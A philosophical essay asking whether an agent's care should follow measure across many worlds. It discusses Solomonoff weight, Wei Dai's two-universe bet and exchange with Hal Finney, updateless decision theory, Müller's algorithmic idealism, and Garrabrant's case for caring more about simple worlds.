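# Should Care Track Measure? Solomonoff Weight, Branch Weight and the Limits of a Finite Agent

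## Measure, Solomonoff weight and the two answers

Ethics and decision theory usually assume there is one world and ask what an agent should do in it. Several ideas in physics and philosophy imply that there are many. On one reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. A large enough universe will contain many regions that look like ours. The broadest idea is the mathematical multiverse, also called Tegmark's Level IV after the physicist Max Tegmark. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, summarizes it as the claim that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. A narrower version includes only structures that a computer could generate.

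Suppose one of these ideas is right, and an act helps people in some worlds and harms people in others. The help and the harm both happen to somebody, whereas an agent who believed in a single world could say that the harm will probably not happen. To choose whether to act, an agent who accepts many worlds has to decide how much the people in each world count.

A measure is a rule that does this. It gives each world (or region, time or branch) a non-negative weight, usually with a total of 1. Take three worlds, A, B and C, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an act that saves ten lives in A, costs six in B and costs eight in C. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.4, so the act looks good. Now count every world alike. The act costs fourteen lives and saves ten, so it looks bad. The two calculations agree on every fact about who lives and who dies, and they differ only in the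 weights. (Only the ratios between weights matter, by the way. Double all three and every act's score doubles, which leaves the ranking of acts as it was.)

Giving every world equal weight may seem the fair default, and it is possible with three worlds but not with infinitely many. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a forum post on how to interpret such weights, Wei Dai (2009) says that they cannot all be equal, and he explains why in the discussion below the post. If there is one world for each integer, the weights add up to infinity when each world gets the same positive weight and to zero when each gets zero, so no equal weight gives the required total of 1.

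Commenters proposed ways to keep the weights equal. One suggested spreading the weight evenly over a continuum, as calculus does with the interval from 0 to 1. But which weighting counts as "equal" depends on how one maps the worlds onto the interval. Another pointed out that physics may allow only finitely many arrangements of matter. Dai answered that the agent needs these weights before it has observed anything, and that even now nobody can be sure the world is finite. So an agent that wants a finite total over an infinite collection has to favour some worlds over others.

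### Solomonoff weight

The best-known proposal for how to favour them comes from the theory of induction. Ray Solomonoff wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, and according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* he published the basic ideas in a report of November 1960. To decide what to believe before any evidence comes in, he assigned a weight to everything that a computer can output.

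To apply it to worlds, we write a world's whole history as a string of bits, x, and fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer output x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter 2007) gives the example of a string that repeats "01" thirty-two times, which has a description far shorter than itself. A patternless string of the same length presumably has no description shorter than writing it out. A world with simple laws and a simple beginning also has a short program, however big it grows, because the program needs to contain only the laws and the starting state.

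The next step is to imagine choosing the program at random. A string of one hundred 1s illustrates the idea for Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*. If fair coin flips produce the string directly, its chance is 2^−100, about one in 10^30, the same as for any other string of a hundred bits. Feed the coin flips to the computer as a program instead, and the hundred 1s come up far more often than a patternless string does, since a short program prints them. The chance that random flips spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^−n, because each further bit has to come up right and so halves the chance. Adding up all the programs that output x gives the Solomonoff weight of x:

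m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p that outputs x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

If every string were a valid program, the weights would add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so the programs of each length would together contribute exactly 1. A computer avoids this if its valid programs are prefix-free, meaning that none is the beginning of another. Hutter describes a machine with this property. It reads its input from left to right without backing up, and the program is whatever it has read by the time it halts. If it halts after reading "0", no other program can start with "0".

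For example, suppose that the valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, and no fifth program can be added, because any other string either begins with one of these four or is the beginning of one. In general, each program's weight is the probability that an endless sequence of coin flips begins with that program. No sequence begins with two different valid programs, so the weights cannot add up to more than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

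The total falls short of 1 because the computer runs forever on some inputs. An agent comparing acts can ignore the shortfall because only ratios affect the comparison. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can compute m(x), since no general method can tell whether a given program will ever halt. As Hutter and colleagues explain, one can only approach the weight from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the contribution of each one that prints x.

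The shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) to m(x), so m(x) is at least that large. The mathematician Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that m(x) is also at most a fixed multiple of 2^−K(x), and that the multiple is the same for every x. The weight of a world is therefore roughly 2^−K(x), and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If one world's shortest program is 300 bits long and another's is 310, their weights are about 2^−300 and 2^−310. Both weights are tiny (the larger is around 5 × 10^−91), but the first is about 2^10, or 1,024, times the second. An agent who cares in proportion to these weights would therefore refuse to let one person die in the 300-bit world to save a thousand in the 310-bit world. The programs differ by only ten bits, and a common way of storing text uses eight for a single letter.

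However, this discount applies to each world individually, and Solomonoff weight discounts complicated worlds much less as a class. There are 1,024 times as many 310-bit strings as 300-bit strings, which leaves room for many more worlds at the greater length. All the 310-bit worlds together therefore need not weigh much less than all the 300-bit ones.

All of this depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and nothing so far determines which language to use. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Changing the universal computer changes K(x) by at most an additive constant that does not depend on x, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translator program. If the translator takes c bits, putting it in front of a program for the old computer gives a program for the new one that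 is only c bits longer. The change can therefore lower the weight of any world by a factor of at most about 2^c, and a translator in the other direction limits how much the weight can rise.

The theorem is quite reassuring when the gap in complexity is very large. If two worlds differ by a million bits, translators of a few thousand bits cannot reverse their order. But the theorem doesn't help with the 300-bit and 310-bit worlds. Suppose the translators take 20 bits each way, far fewer than any real translator needs. The theorem then allows the first world to rise to 320 bits and the second to fall to 290, which would make the second about a billion times heavier. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point with strings. On a natural machine, an unbroken run of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, while on a machine he calls "gruesome" the reverse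 is true.

Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of computer eventually stops mattering, because forecasts based on two different computers almost surely converge as the data come in. Neth sets out this reply before criticising it. It is a reasonable point about forecasting, at least for the uncomputable ideal. It is much less helpful for weights of care, because someone deciding how much the inhabitants of two existing worlds count relative to each other has no stream of data that would make the two computers' weights converge.

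The positive case for Solomonoff weight also comes from forecasting. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates a sequence of bits, a predictor using his weights makes a total expected squared error of at most K × (ln 2)/2, where K is the complexity of the process. For a process of 300 bits, the bound is about 104 over an infinite number of predictions. This guarantee is a reason to use the weights for belief, but it is disputed whether there is any reason to use them for care.

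### What the weights are weights of

What a measure is, how much weight each world gets, and whether care ought to follow the weights are separate questions, and answering one leaves the others open. It is easy to confuse them by inferring that a world with a thousand times the measure matters a thousand times as much.

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* discusses four readings of what a measure is, all of which he had considered or held at some point. In the most familiar, only one possible world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and that we would have to be very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. In another reading, all the worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which of them one is in. But before any observation, there seems to be no reason to expect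 one world rather than another, and equal weights are impossible.

The remaining two readings matter most here. The first is that worlds differ in how real they are, and a measure gives each world's degree of existence, which people who hold this view often call "reality fluid". The second is that all the worlds are equally real, and the weights represent how much an agent cares about each, which makes the measure a caring measure. Dai leans towards the second reading because every choice of weights is partly arbitrary (Solomonoff weight depends on a choice of computer), and he finds arbitrariness easier to accept in values than in facts about the world.

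Two such different readings can fit the same numbers because decision theory uses only the product of each world's weight and the value of what happens there. That product is the same whether 0.6 is the degree to which world A exists or the degree to which the agent cares about it, so the agent's choices alone cannot show which reading is right.

Treating the weights as a matter of care does not make them arbitrary. One commenter asked Dai why, if weights are only care, people shouldn't put all of them on worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai replied that people don't in fact care this way, since they also want to act well in the worlds where their wishes fail. He asked whether the commenter would really start spending his money on lottery tickets if he learned that every possible world is real. On this view, the weights are part of the agent's values, and moral philosophy should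 examine them just as it examines what the agent wants within a single world.

How much weight each world gets is a separate question. Solomonoff weight is one rule for assigning it. Quantum mechanics has another rule, branch weight, for its branches, and a proposal called UDASSA extends Solomonoff weight from whole worlds to moments of experience within them. Each of these rules is compatible with either reading. For example, someone who uses Solomonoff weight may hold that simple worlds exist more, or that all worlds exist equally and simple ones deserve more care.

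The choice of reading changes what it means to ask whether care ought to follow measure. If measure is degree of existence, the question is a real ethical one about whether a person's pain matters less because the person exists less. If measure is a caring measure, care follows it by definition, so the question must instead be whether an agent's care ought to match a particular rule, such as Solomonoff weight.

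### Deciding without reweighting

The choice of weights would matter less to an ordinary Bayesian agent as it learned more. On discovering which world it is in, such an agent sets the weight of the others to zero. Much of the literature on care and measure instead assumes an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. This agent chooses the best policy according to the weights it started with. McAllister (2011) gives a later version of the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before receiving any input, the agent computes the expected utility of following each possible rule for turning inputs into actions, and picks the best. When an input arrives, it follows that rule.

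Dai's example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. The agent has $100, and the outcome depends on a fair coin. On heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it foresees that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and drops the tails world from its calculations will keep its money. If the predictor is perfect, then by the starting weights a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing is worth $100. So the updateless agent pays even when it knows the coin came up heads, for the sake of the world where it came up tails.

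Most decisions are not like this, because the agent's response to what it has just seen usually makes no difference in worlds where it would have seen something else. Those worlds then drop out of the comparison. When a choice does affect several worlds, the agent still uses its starting weights. With Solomonoff weights, an agent that found itself in the 310-bit world, and whose choice also affected the 300-bit world, would still give the 300-bit world about a thousand times the weight of its own. Dai remarks that the caring reading fits this theory well. An agent looking at a coin that shows heads still gives tails a weight of 0.5, and it is less odd to call that weight a degree of concern than a degree of belief.

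Weights on single worlds also can't represent every preference an updateless agent could have, because in general its preferences range over whole collections of world-histories at once. Dai notes that a set of weights plus a value for each world is enough only if what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others. For instance, no measure captures the preference of an agent that wants some good thing to happen in at least one world and cares little about how many more it happens in.

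### The tracking view and the limit view

The tracking view is that an agent ought to care about things in proportion to their measure. If one world has a thousand times the measure of another, a benefit in the first world counts a thousand times as much as the same benefit to the same number of people in the second. Some hold this view because they think measure is degree of existence, others because they think simplicity is itself a good reason to care.

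The limit view gives Solomonoff weight a much smaller role. An agent of finite complexity can hold only weightings of finite complexity, and by the dominance theorem, Solomonoff weight is at least a fixed fraction of every weighting that a program can compute. So Solomonoff weight bounds how such an agent can spread its care. According to the limit view, it does only this, leaving open how the agent ought to spread its care within the bound.

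A person can reject the tracking view without accepting the limit view. They might hold that a life counts the same in every world that contains it, accept that the resulting sums may be infinite, and deny that the abilities of finite agents bear on what matters. Or they might doubt that the bound constrains anyone much, since the fixed fraction can be tiny. The limit view concerns only Solomonoff weight, so someone who holds it about possible worlds may still think that care should track branch weight among the branches of a single quantum state.

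## A bet across two universes of unequal measure

Eight years before the 2009 forum posts, Wei Dai asked whether care has to follow measure. His post, *relevance of the real measure* (Dai, 2001), appeared on a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists. In it, he imagines that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Both are deterministic, and their histories are identical until a time T, when somebody performs an experiment in each. The outcome will be "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, an agent can bet $10 at even odds that the outcome will be "a". If it takes the bet, it gains $10 in A and loses $10 in B.

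The standard advice is to take the bet, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But this sum multiplies each result by the measure of the universe where it happens, which assumes that the agent cares in proportion to measure. An agent that cares only about B scores the bet at −10 and refuses, while one that counts the two universes equally scores it at zero and is indifferent. All three agents agree about what happens in A and B. Dai concludes that measure affects a decision only if it enters the agent's utility function, and he sees no reason why it must.

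He goes further and says an agent could rationally refuse even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0, because B would still have some sort of "platonic existence". This is much harder to accept, because if measure 0 means B isn't real, an agent who gives up money in A for the sake of B helps nobody. The original case doesn't depend on this claim, since both universes have some measure and somebody in B really loses $10.

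Dai points out that the reply "most people behave as if they follow the real measure" already uses measure to count people. If B is full of people who care only about B, an agent who also cares only about B has no reason to accept that count.

### The exchange with Hal Finney

The cryptographer Hal Finney replied that a theory of all universes needs a link between those universes and what we experience, because otherwise it would explain nothing about what anyone observes. He argued that measure provides this link. Before T, the agent's mental state occurs in both A and B. In Finney's view, the agent's chance of going on to experience "a" is proportional to the measure of A, so it should expect "a" with probability 0.9.

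Finney compared Dai's odd bettor to a gambler in a single universe who bets against an outcome with a 90% chance because he cares only about how he fares in the unlikely case. Finney granted that this is rational in a certain sense. But the gambler will very probably lose his money, and Finney thought an agent who ignores measure should expect to do equally badly.

Dai was willing to grant the link, but he answered that utility should concern the external world, and that an agent who cared only about its own experience would do best to run simulations of its favourite moments over and over. Finney would not rule out that this is the best way to live, though he noted that it might leave one exposed to unexpected threats. I think Dai's later example is better. People write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see, so someone who will probably never observe B may still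 have reason to care about it.

George Levy, another member of the list, described how the two kinds of care can lead to very different choices. An agent that cares only about its own continued existence could endorse a plan to die unless it wins the lottery, since it will only ever experience winning. If it also cares about its family, who live on in the universes where it dies, it should keep working and buy life insurance.

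Dai's second objection to the comparison with the gambler was that people who stake everything on unlikely outcomes do badly in a single universe, and evolution eliminates them, but this doesn't happen across two universes. Suppose that one population always bets on "a" and another always bets on "b". The first does well in A and badly in B, and the second does the reverse, so each flourishes in the universe it cares about. The first does better overall only if A counts for more than B, which is the point in dispute. Finney accepted that there is some symmetry here but said that measure breaks it, because each of us is more likely to encounter high-measure worlds and the people in them. That may be true, but it relies again on the link between measure and experience, and evolution gives that link no independent support.

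Finney's remaining argument was about simulations. Imagine programming two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants and adding a parameter that labels one 0.9 and the other 0.1. The label makes no difference to their lives, so he inferred that real measure can't be a mere label. Perhaps running the first world nine times as often would make its inhabitants likelier to experience it. Finney himself did not find this very helpful, since it needs assumptions as arbitrary as the link it is supposed to explain. Dai replied that nine runs feel no different from one to the people inside, and that it isn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about a world because somebody has run it nine times. (Whether repeated runs of a mind carry more moral weight is a question in its own right.)

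As an alternative, Dai proposed giving up objective measure. In this view, all possible universes exist, and a measure appears only in the utility function, where it specifies how much an agent cares about each universe. This was an early statement of the caring reading.

### The Speed prior

The exchange grew out of a dispute between Dai and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber over which measure is the real one. Schmidhuber favoured the Speed prior, which penalizes a world for the time it takes to compute as well as for the length of its program. Doubling the running time roughly halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. In the accompanying account of where reality comes from, a "Great Programmer" runs every program using an algorithm called FAST, which gives a program half as much computing time for each extra bit of its length.

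Solomonoff weight ignores running time, whereas the Speed prior gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute. As far as anyone knows, the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum computer grows exponentially with the quantum computer's size, so the Speed prior gives very little weight to a world that contains a big one. Dai pointed out that an agent who weights its care by the Speed prior should act as if it expects large-scale quantum computation to be impossible.

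Dai asked why, even if FAST did generate the multiverse, he should care about each universe in proportion to its Speed prior and not by some other measure of his choosing. Finney answered that Dai should care because he lives in that reality and it affects him, and that nobody can choose whatever reality they like. Dai asked why it should affect him in this particular way.

Finney's answer seems too quick. How much computing time a universe received is a fact about how it came to exist. It is relevant to care only if more computing time gives the inhabitants more experience or makes a given person more likely to be among them, and neither follows from a description of FAST.

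### Four readings of the 0.9

The readings that Dai later listed in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* give the 0.9 four different meanings. If only one universe is real, 0.9 is the agent's confidence that universe A is the real one, and the bet is an ordinary gamble. Besides raising objections about arbitrariness and luck, Dai argues that the agent knows nothing about whatever process determines which world is real, which leaves the source of the 0.9 unexplained.

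If both universes are real and 0.9 is the agent's confidence that it is in A, that figure seems even stranger. Everything the agent has seen before T is the same in both universes, so nothing favours A. Dai could object that equal weights are impossible across infinitely many worlds, but an agent can easily weight two worlds equally, which makes the bet worth exactly zero.

The forum post *PSA* proposes counting every universe in full even when there are infinitely many. It drops the requirement of a finite total and uses numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, following work by the philosopher Toby Ord. The main problem is that the result of an infinite sum can then depend on the order in which one adds the universes. If the only principled order starts from short programs, simplicity again affects the result.

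On the reading that A is more real than B, Dai again objects that information is missing, since nobody knows what process distributes reality fluid or why A should get more of it. On the caring reading, 0.9 is how much the agent cares about A, so taking the bet follows trivially. Dai leans towards this reading, though he concedes that it could also be described as adding another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where perhaps nobody will ever solve it.

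Genes carry information about the world, so evolution might supply the starting weights. Dai says we can trust such weights only to the extent that evolution approximates a Bayesian learner, and that learner would have needed starting weights too.

Dai's list leaves open a puzzle that a commenter raised about the caring reading. An altruist who has seen a coin land tails may still care about the people in worlds where it landed heads. She is almost certain that it landed tails in her world, so her degree of certainty can't simply be her degree of care. The commenter suggested that a probability also reflects how much she can influence each world by acting on her values. This suggestion fits Dai's updateless approach.

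### Why choices cannot separate weight from value

Seeing someone take Dai's bet doesn't settle the matter, because two agents can value the bet equally for different reasons. The first agent gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, and values $10 equally in both universes, so its total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 − 1 = 8. The second gives the universes equal weight but thinks money matters more in A, so it values the gain there at 18 and the loss in B at 2. Its total is 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 − 1 = 8.

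Other bets don't tell them apart either. Offer each agent $1 in A against a loss of $9 in B. The first gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The second values a dollar at 1.8 in A and 0.2 in B, so it gets 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.8 = 0, and both are indifferent. In general, one can swap any set of positive weights for any other, as long as one multiplies the value of everything in each world by its old weight divided by its new weight. (Zero is an exception, since no rescaling brings back a world with no weight.)

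To recover the weights from choices, an observer needs an extra assumption, such as that a dollar or a life is worth the same in both universes. This is a moral assumption, and the second agent denies it. Even with it, the observer learns that the agent's weights are 0.9 and 0.1 but not which of the four readings is right.

Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* gives a more general result, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant, with earlier versions by Vladimir Nesov and by the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Every event E, including the agent's own acts, has a probability P(E) and an expected value V(E). Demski defines Q(E) = P(E) × V(E) and draws the event as an arrow that extends P(E) to the right and Q(E) upwards. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows, because both coordinates add.

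The value of an event is now the slope of its arrow, Q/P, and the agent prefers the steeper of two arrows. Stretching or rotating the whole picture therefore doesn't change the agent's choices, as long as the probabilities stay positive and the picture isn't reflected. Stretching it upwards multiplies all values by a constant, which is well known to leave choices unchanged. Rotation is more surprising because it changes probabilities and values together.

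In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork is equally likely to be in Left World or Right World. In Left World the left path is worth +1 and the right path −1. In Right World the right path is worth +0.5 and the left path −0.5. If the traveller is also unsure which path he will take, each of the four combinations of world and path has probability 1/4. Going left has an expected value of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and going right has an expected value of −0.25, so he goes left.

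Rotating the picture by 30 degrees widens the gap between the two paths in Left World from 2 to about 4. It also changes the probabilities, so that going left becomes evidence that the traveller is in Right World, with a probability of about 75%. Left still beats right, by 0.97 to 0.29, so somebody who saw only his choices could not tell which set of beliefs he had.

It is certainly odd that his choice of path should be evidence about a hidden fact. Demski agrees, but says it follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Other axioms, such as Leonard Savage's, make the rotation impossible, but Demski considers that cheating. A commenter offered a more ordinary example from finance. Traders price derivatives as if investors were indifferent to risk, using "risk-neutral" probabilities that differ from the actual chances. The actual chances combined with a dislike of risk explain the same behaviour.

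Another commenter was not persuaded that probability and value are inseparable, and preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives the rules of probability from consistency requirements on belief before introducing utilities. This is a reasonable way to separate the two, but it relies on something other than choice, as a believer in objective measure must also do.

### Measure as a guide to experience

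Finney appealed to experience, but he asserted the link between measure and experience without deriving it. The physicist Markus Müller has since built a theory on that link. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he takes the basic question of physics to be what one should expect to experience next, rather than what the world is like.

Müller starts with "self states", the patterns that observers are at given moments. For a human, one might picture the pattern of connections in the brain. His first postulate is that an observer's self state determines everything about the observer, including all inferences about its past and future. His second is that the next self state is random, with the probabilities that some universal method of induction would assign.

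In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, x, and each step adds a 0 or a 1. The chance that the next bit is b is M(b|x), the probability that a universal computer running on random input will print b after it has printed x. Solomonoff used this rule to predict what an unknown process will do next, and Müller takes it to be the law that experience itself follows.

Müller uses a theorem to explain why experience of this kind would look like life in an orderly world. For any computable process μ whose shortest program has K(μ) bits, there is a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) that the observer's chances converge to those of μ as the string grows. The observer can then treat μ as the external world it lives in. This lower bound is higher for simpler processes. Although it is only a lower bound, it suggests that observers should not be surprised to find themselves in worlds with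 simple laws.

Before time T, the agent's self state is the same in A and in B, so on Müller's view there is no fact about which universe it is in, only a chance that its next state will contain the outcome "a". If this chance is 0.9, the agent should expect to win, whatever it cares about. The number of copies doesn't matter either. Some cosmological theories imply that Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from drifting matter, vastly outnumber ordinary ones, but Müller holds that you should never bet on being one.

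This is the best available version of Finney's argument, but it is unfinished. In the simple version, every self state contains a complete record of its past, though no human brain does, and Müller is working on a replacement. The argument also faces the old problem of which computer to choose. Müller counts as predictions only the results that hold for every choice, so a figure like 0.9 has no definite meaning until the record is long enough for different computers' forecasts to converge.

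Even a finished theory would support the tracking view only for selfish choices. It would imply that a selfish agent should take the bet, but not whom a person writing a will should benefit, because she expects to experience none of the results. To cover her choice, a defender of the tracking view has to add that other people's experiences count in proportion to the same likelihoods, which Müller's two postulates don't include.

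### Whether anyone could observe degree of existence

David Matolcsi raises a different objection to objective measure in the series of essays that ends with *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He argues that if measure is degree of existence, nobody could ever get evidence about how it is distributed. If his side of the room had a great deal of reality fluid and the other side had very little, he would notice nothing when he walked across. At most he could infer that his present moment has a fair amount, and one data point is very weak evidence about the distribution.

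Dai's two universes make this objection precise. One hypothesis gives A a measure of 0.9 and B a measure of 0.1, and the other reverses these numbers. Under both, everybody in A sees "a" and everybody in B sees "b", so an observer who sees "a" learns that she is in A but nothing about its measure. Her observation favours the first hypothesis by nine to one only if she assumes that she was more likely to find herself in the universe with more measure. That assumption is Finney's link, and it is hard to see how she could test it separately.

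Matolcsi doubts that people should make even the inference from "I am experiencing this moment" to "this moment has high measure". Someone in a moment with little reality fluid may influence later moments that have a lot, and she will plan badly for them if she wrongly believes her own moment has high measure. The inference could also mislead people in simulations. Most of the reality fluid might lie in worlds with seven spatial dimensions, whose inhabitants run many simulations of three-dimensional worlds. The people in those simulations would wrongly conclude that three-dimensional worlds are the most real.

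I doubt any of this refutes Müller, whose likelihoods at least concern what comes next. If a rule assigned a high probability to chaos tomorrow, an orderly day would count against it. But the caring reading has to explain why the past success of simple laws should matter to an agent free to choose its weights.

Matolcsi responds by rejecting Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. He suspects that simplicity appeals to people as a starting point only because they have already seen how well simple laws work. He gives about 0.1% of his care to mathematically simple worlds as such and divides the rest among many other distributions, including one that favours the most dramatic worlds.

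He then asks where his choices can matter. His surroundings look simple, so his acts serve the 0.1% directly. For each of the other distributions, he gives 0.1% weight to the idea that the best way to influence it is through a simple-looking world, then cuts this to a quarter because such stories are contrived. Together the others then contribute about 0.025%, a fifth of the 0.125% total. He discounts them further, mostly because he has no idea how to help a dramatic world from here, which brings their share down to about 1%. He admits that the numbers are "kind of made up", but they illustrate how an agent with very unusual weights could act much like everyone else because of what it has observed.

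### Is induction a kind of caring?

Some critics object to describing probabilities as care. They argue that people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because they find the norms behind induction compelling, not because they care more about the worlds where it rises, since someone who dreads the morning expects it just as firmly. *PSA* contains a related complaint, that intuitively our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether Dai was conflating what it is rational to believe with what it is rational to do.

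Part of this dispute is about the word "caring". A high caring measure on worlds where the sun rises means only that the agent considers it more important to act well in them, not that it wishes for them or finds them pleasant. A reply to the commenter also suggested treating rational belief as a special case of rational action. If a scoring rule rewards accuracy in the right way, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

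However, the objection exposes a gap in Dai's argument from arbitrariness. He reasons that evidence can't fix the starting weights, and that arbitrariness is easiest to tolerate in our values. But evidence and logic can't fix the norms of induction either, and those are standards for belief. The starting weights might be standards for belief too. In that case, the agent before time T could be right to expect "a" with probability 0.9 whatever its values, and could still turn down the bet out of concern for the people in B, who will certainly be $10 poorer if it accepts.

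## Caring more about simple worlds when every world exists

Dai gave his two universes measures of 0.9 and 0.1, and he and Finney argued over whether an agent had to respect those numbers. One can go further and suppose that every mathematical structure exists and none exists more than any other, so there are no such numbers. Every possible experience would then happen to somebody. Anyone alive today would have a continuation in which tomorrow is ordinary and another in which purple pumpkins fall from the sky.

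The pumpkin example comes from Benja Fallenstein, who wrote about this multiverse in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014). Both continuations are equally real, so it is unclear why anyone should plan for the ordinary one.

If every experience occurs, orderly ones occur too, so having an orderly past is no evidence against the theory. We can't add that most observers see an orderly world, because "most" has no meaning in an infinite collection without a measure. Some attacks on the theory have the same problem. Nevin Climenhaga, quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, objects that it predicts most observers would be Boltzmann brains. A commenter on Benya's post thought we should be enormously surprised to find ourselves in a world that looks simple, because most complex worlds don't. Both objections assume a measure, and someone who denies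 that there is one can reject that assumption.

On this proposal, we should plan for an ordinary tomorrow because we care more about it, and we care more because a much shorter program generates it. Suppose a woman is deciding tonight whether to spend tomorrow in her cellar. Staying there would waste a day if tomorrow is ordinary. If pumpkins fall, it would save her life, which we can value at 30,000 days. She can't tell the two worlds apart tonight, so she makes the same choice in both. If she counted them equally, she would choose the cellar. But if the pumpkins add 100 bits to the world's program, which is probably far too few, the pumpkin world has only 2^−100 of the ordinary world's weight. That reduces the value of the 30,000 days to about 2 × 10^−26 of an ordinary day, so she should go out as usual.

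A short program can run every other program in turn, so every world, including the one with the pumpkins, is part of a very simple one. Benya therefore refines the calculation by applying the weights to places within worlds instead of whole worlds. A place counts for a lot only if both the world and the place within it are simple to describe.

Even if physicists discovered a very short law that matched every experiment, running that law might not produce us. Benya imagines somebody intervening in Earth's history so that orchids never evolved. The people on that Earth would do the same experiments, find the same law, and wrongly conclude that it generates them. We could be making the same mistake, if orchids evolved here only because of an intervention. Before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we live in the simple world. But by simplicity weights, it's still best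 for everybody in this position to act as if they do, because the people who are right count for so much more.

### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant had defended this way of caring a few days earlier in his dialogue *Preferences without Existence* (2014). One speaker describes creatures that evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes according to a simple rule. One creature has worked out how to build a doomsday device. The second speaker hopes the others will stop him, and still hopes so after hearing that nobody is simulating the creatures any more. The rule and the starting position determine what happens to them, whether or not a computer calculates it. Then the grid turns out to follow a different rule, which takes millions of bits to describe. The second speaker still hopes the creatures survive, but much less strongly.

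This preference doesn't require some worlds to exist more than others, but Garrabrant thinks it can serve every purpose of a belief in simple worlds. The second speaker cares more about actions in the cases where things turn out simple, and so prepares for those cases. When asked whether this is the same as expecting them, the speaker wonders what the difference would be. Matolcsi (2026) takes a similar view of surprise in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describing it as getting into a situation one made no plans for and comparing it to losing a bet.

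Readers soon accused Garrabrant of favouritism. One pointed out that very different laws of physics could produce the same person, and argued that it makes little sense to care less about somebody because their physics is more complex. If complex worlds were less real, that might justify caring less about the people in them. But Garrabrant had given up the idea that some worlds are more real than others, and the critic thought he could no longer use that justification.

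Like Dai, Garrabrant begins his defence by arguing that infinitely many worlds can't all have equal weight. He adds that one can't appeal to the number of worlds either. By his weights, a world whose description is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as important (2^20 is 1,048,576), which sounds like letting a million people die to save one. He replies that he is comparing two infinite clusters of worlds, and that there is no fact about which is larger.

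Whole numbers show why. We can give each even number ten odd numbers of its own: 0 gets the odd numbers from 1 to 19, 2 gets those from 21 to 39, and so on. This makes the odd numbers look ten times as numerous. But we can equally give each odd number ten even numbers of its own, which makes the even numbers look ten times as numerous. So a critic who says Garrabrant neglects the larger group needs a measure to say which group is larger, and Garrabrant denies that there is one.

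An agent who decides by adding up weighted results needs some weighting, and Garrabrant picks the one that seems to him closest to caring about everything equally. If each world comes from an infinite tape of 0s and 1s, which a universal computer reads as its program, and all tapes count equally, then a share of 2^−n of the tapes begins with any particular n-bit program, as with the coin flips. If the computer never reads past that program, all those tapes produce the same world. Simple worlds get more weight because a larger share of the tapes produces them, and Garrabrant concludes that his weighting is the fair one.

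### Are equal tapes equal worlds?

We can test the last step on a small multiverse, in which the earlier computer's only valid programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, each generate a different world. Weighting the four worlds equally gives each 1/4, while weighting the tapes equally gives the worlds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. So the two methods can give different weights even when both are possible. Worlds can't be weighted equally when there are infinitely many of them, but that doesn't make weighting tapes equally a way of weighting worlds equally.

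Garrabrant's point about infinite clusters is also a problem for his own argument. Infinitely many tapes begin with any given program, however long, and we can pair them one to one with the tapes that begin with 0. If such pairings show that neither of two clusters of worlds is larger, they show the same about clusters of tapes. The claim that half the tapes begin with 0 depends on a measure, the one that fair coin flips produce. This measure is a natural choice because it stays the same if we swap 0 and 1 at any position on the tape, but it's hard to see why treating symbols equally should amount to treating people fairly.

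The familiar problem of choosing a computer makes things worse. Matolcsi describes a convoluted machine with "Bigfoot is standing next door" built into its programming language. Someone who treats that machine's tapes equally could give the Bigfoot world a lot of weight and claim to be as fair as Garrabrant.

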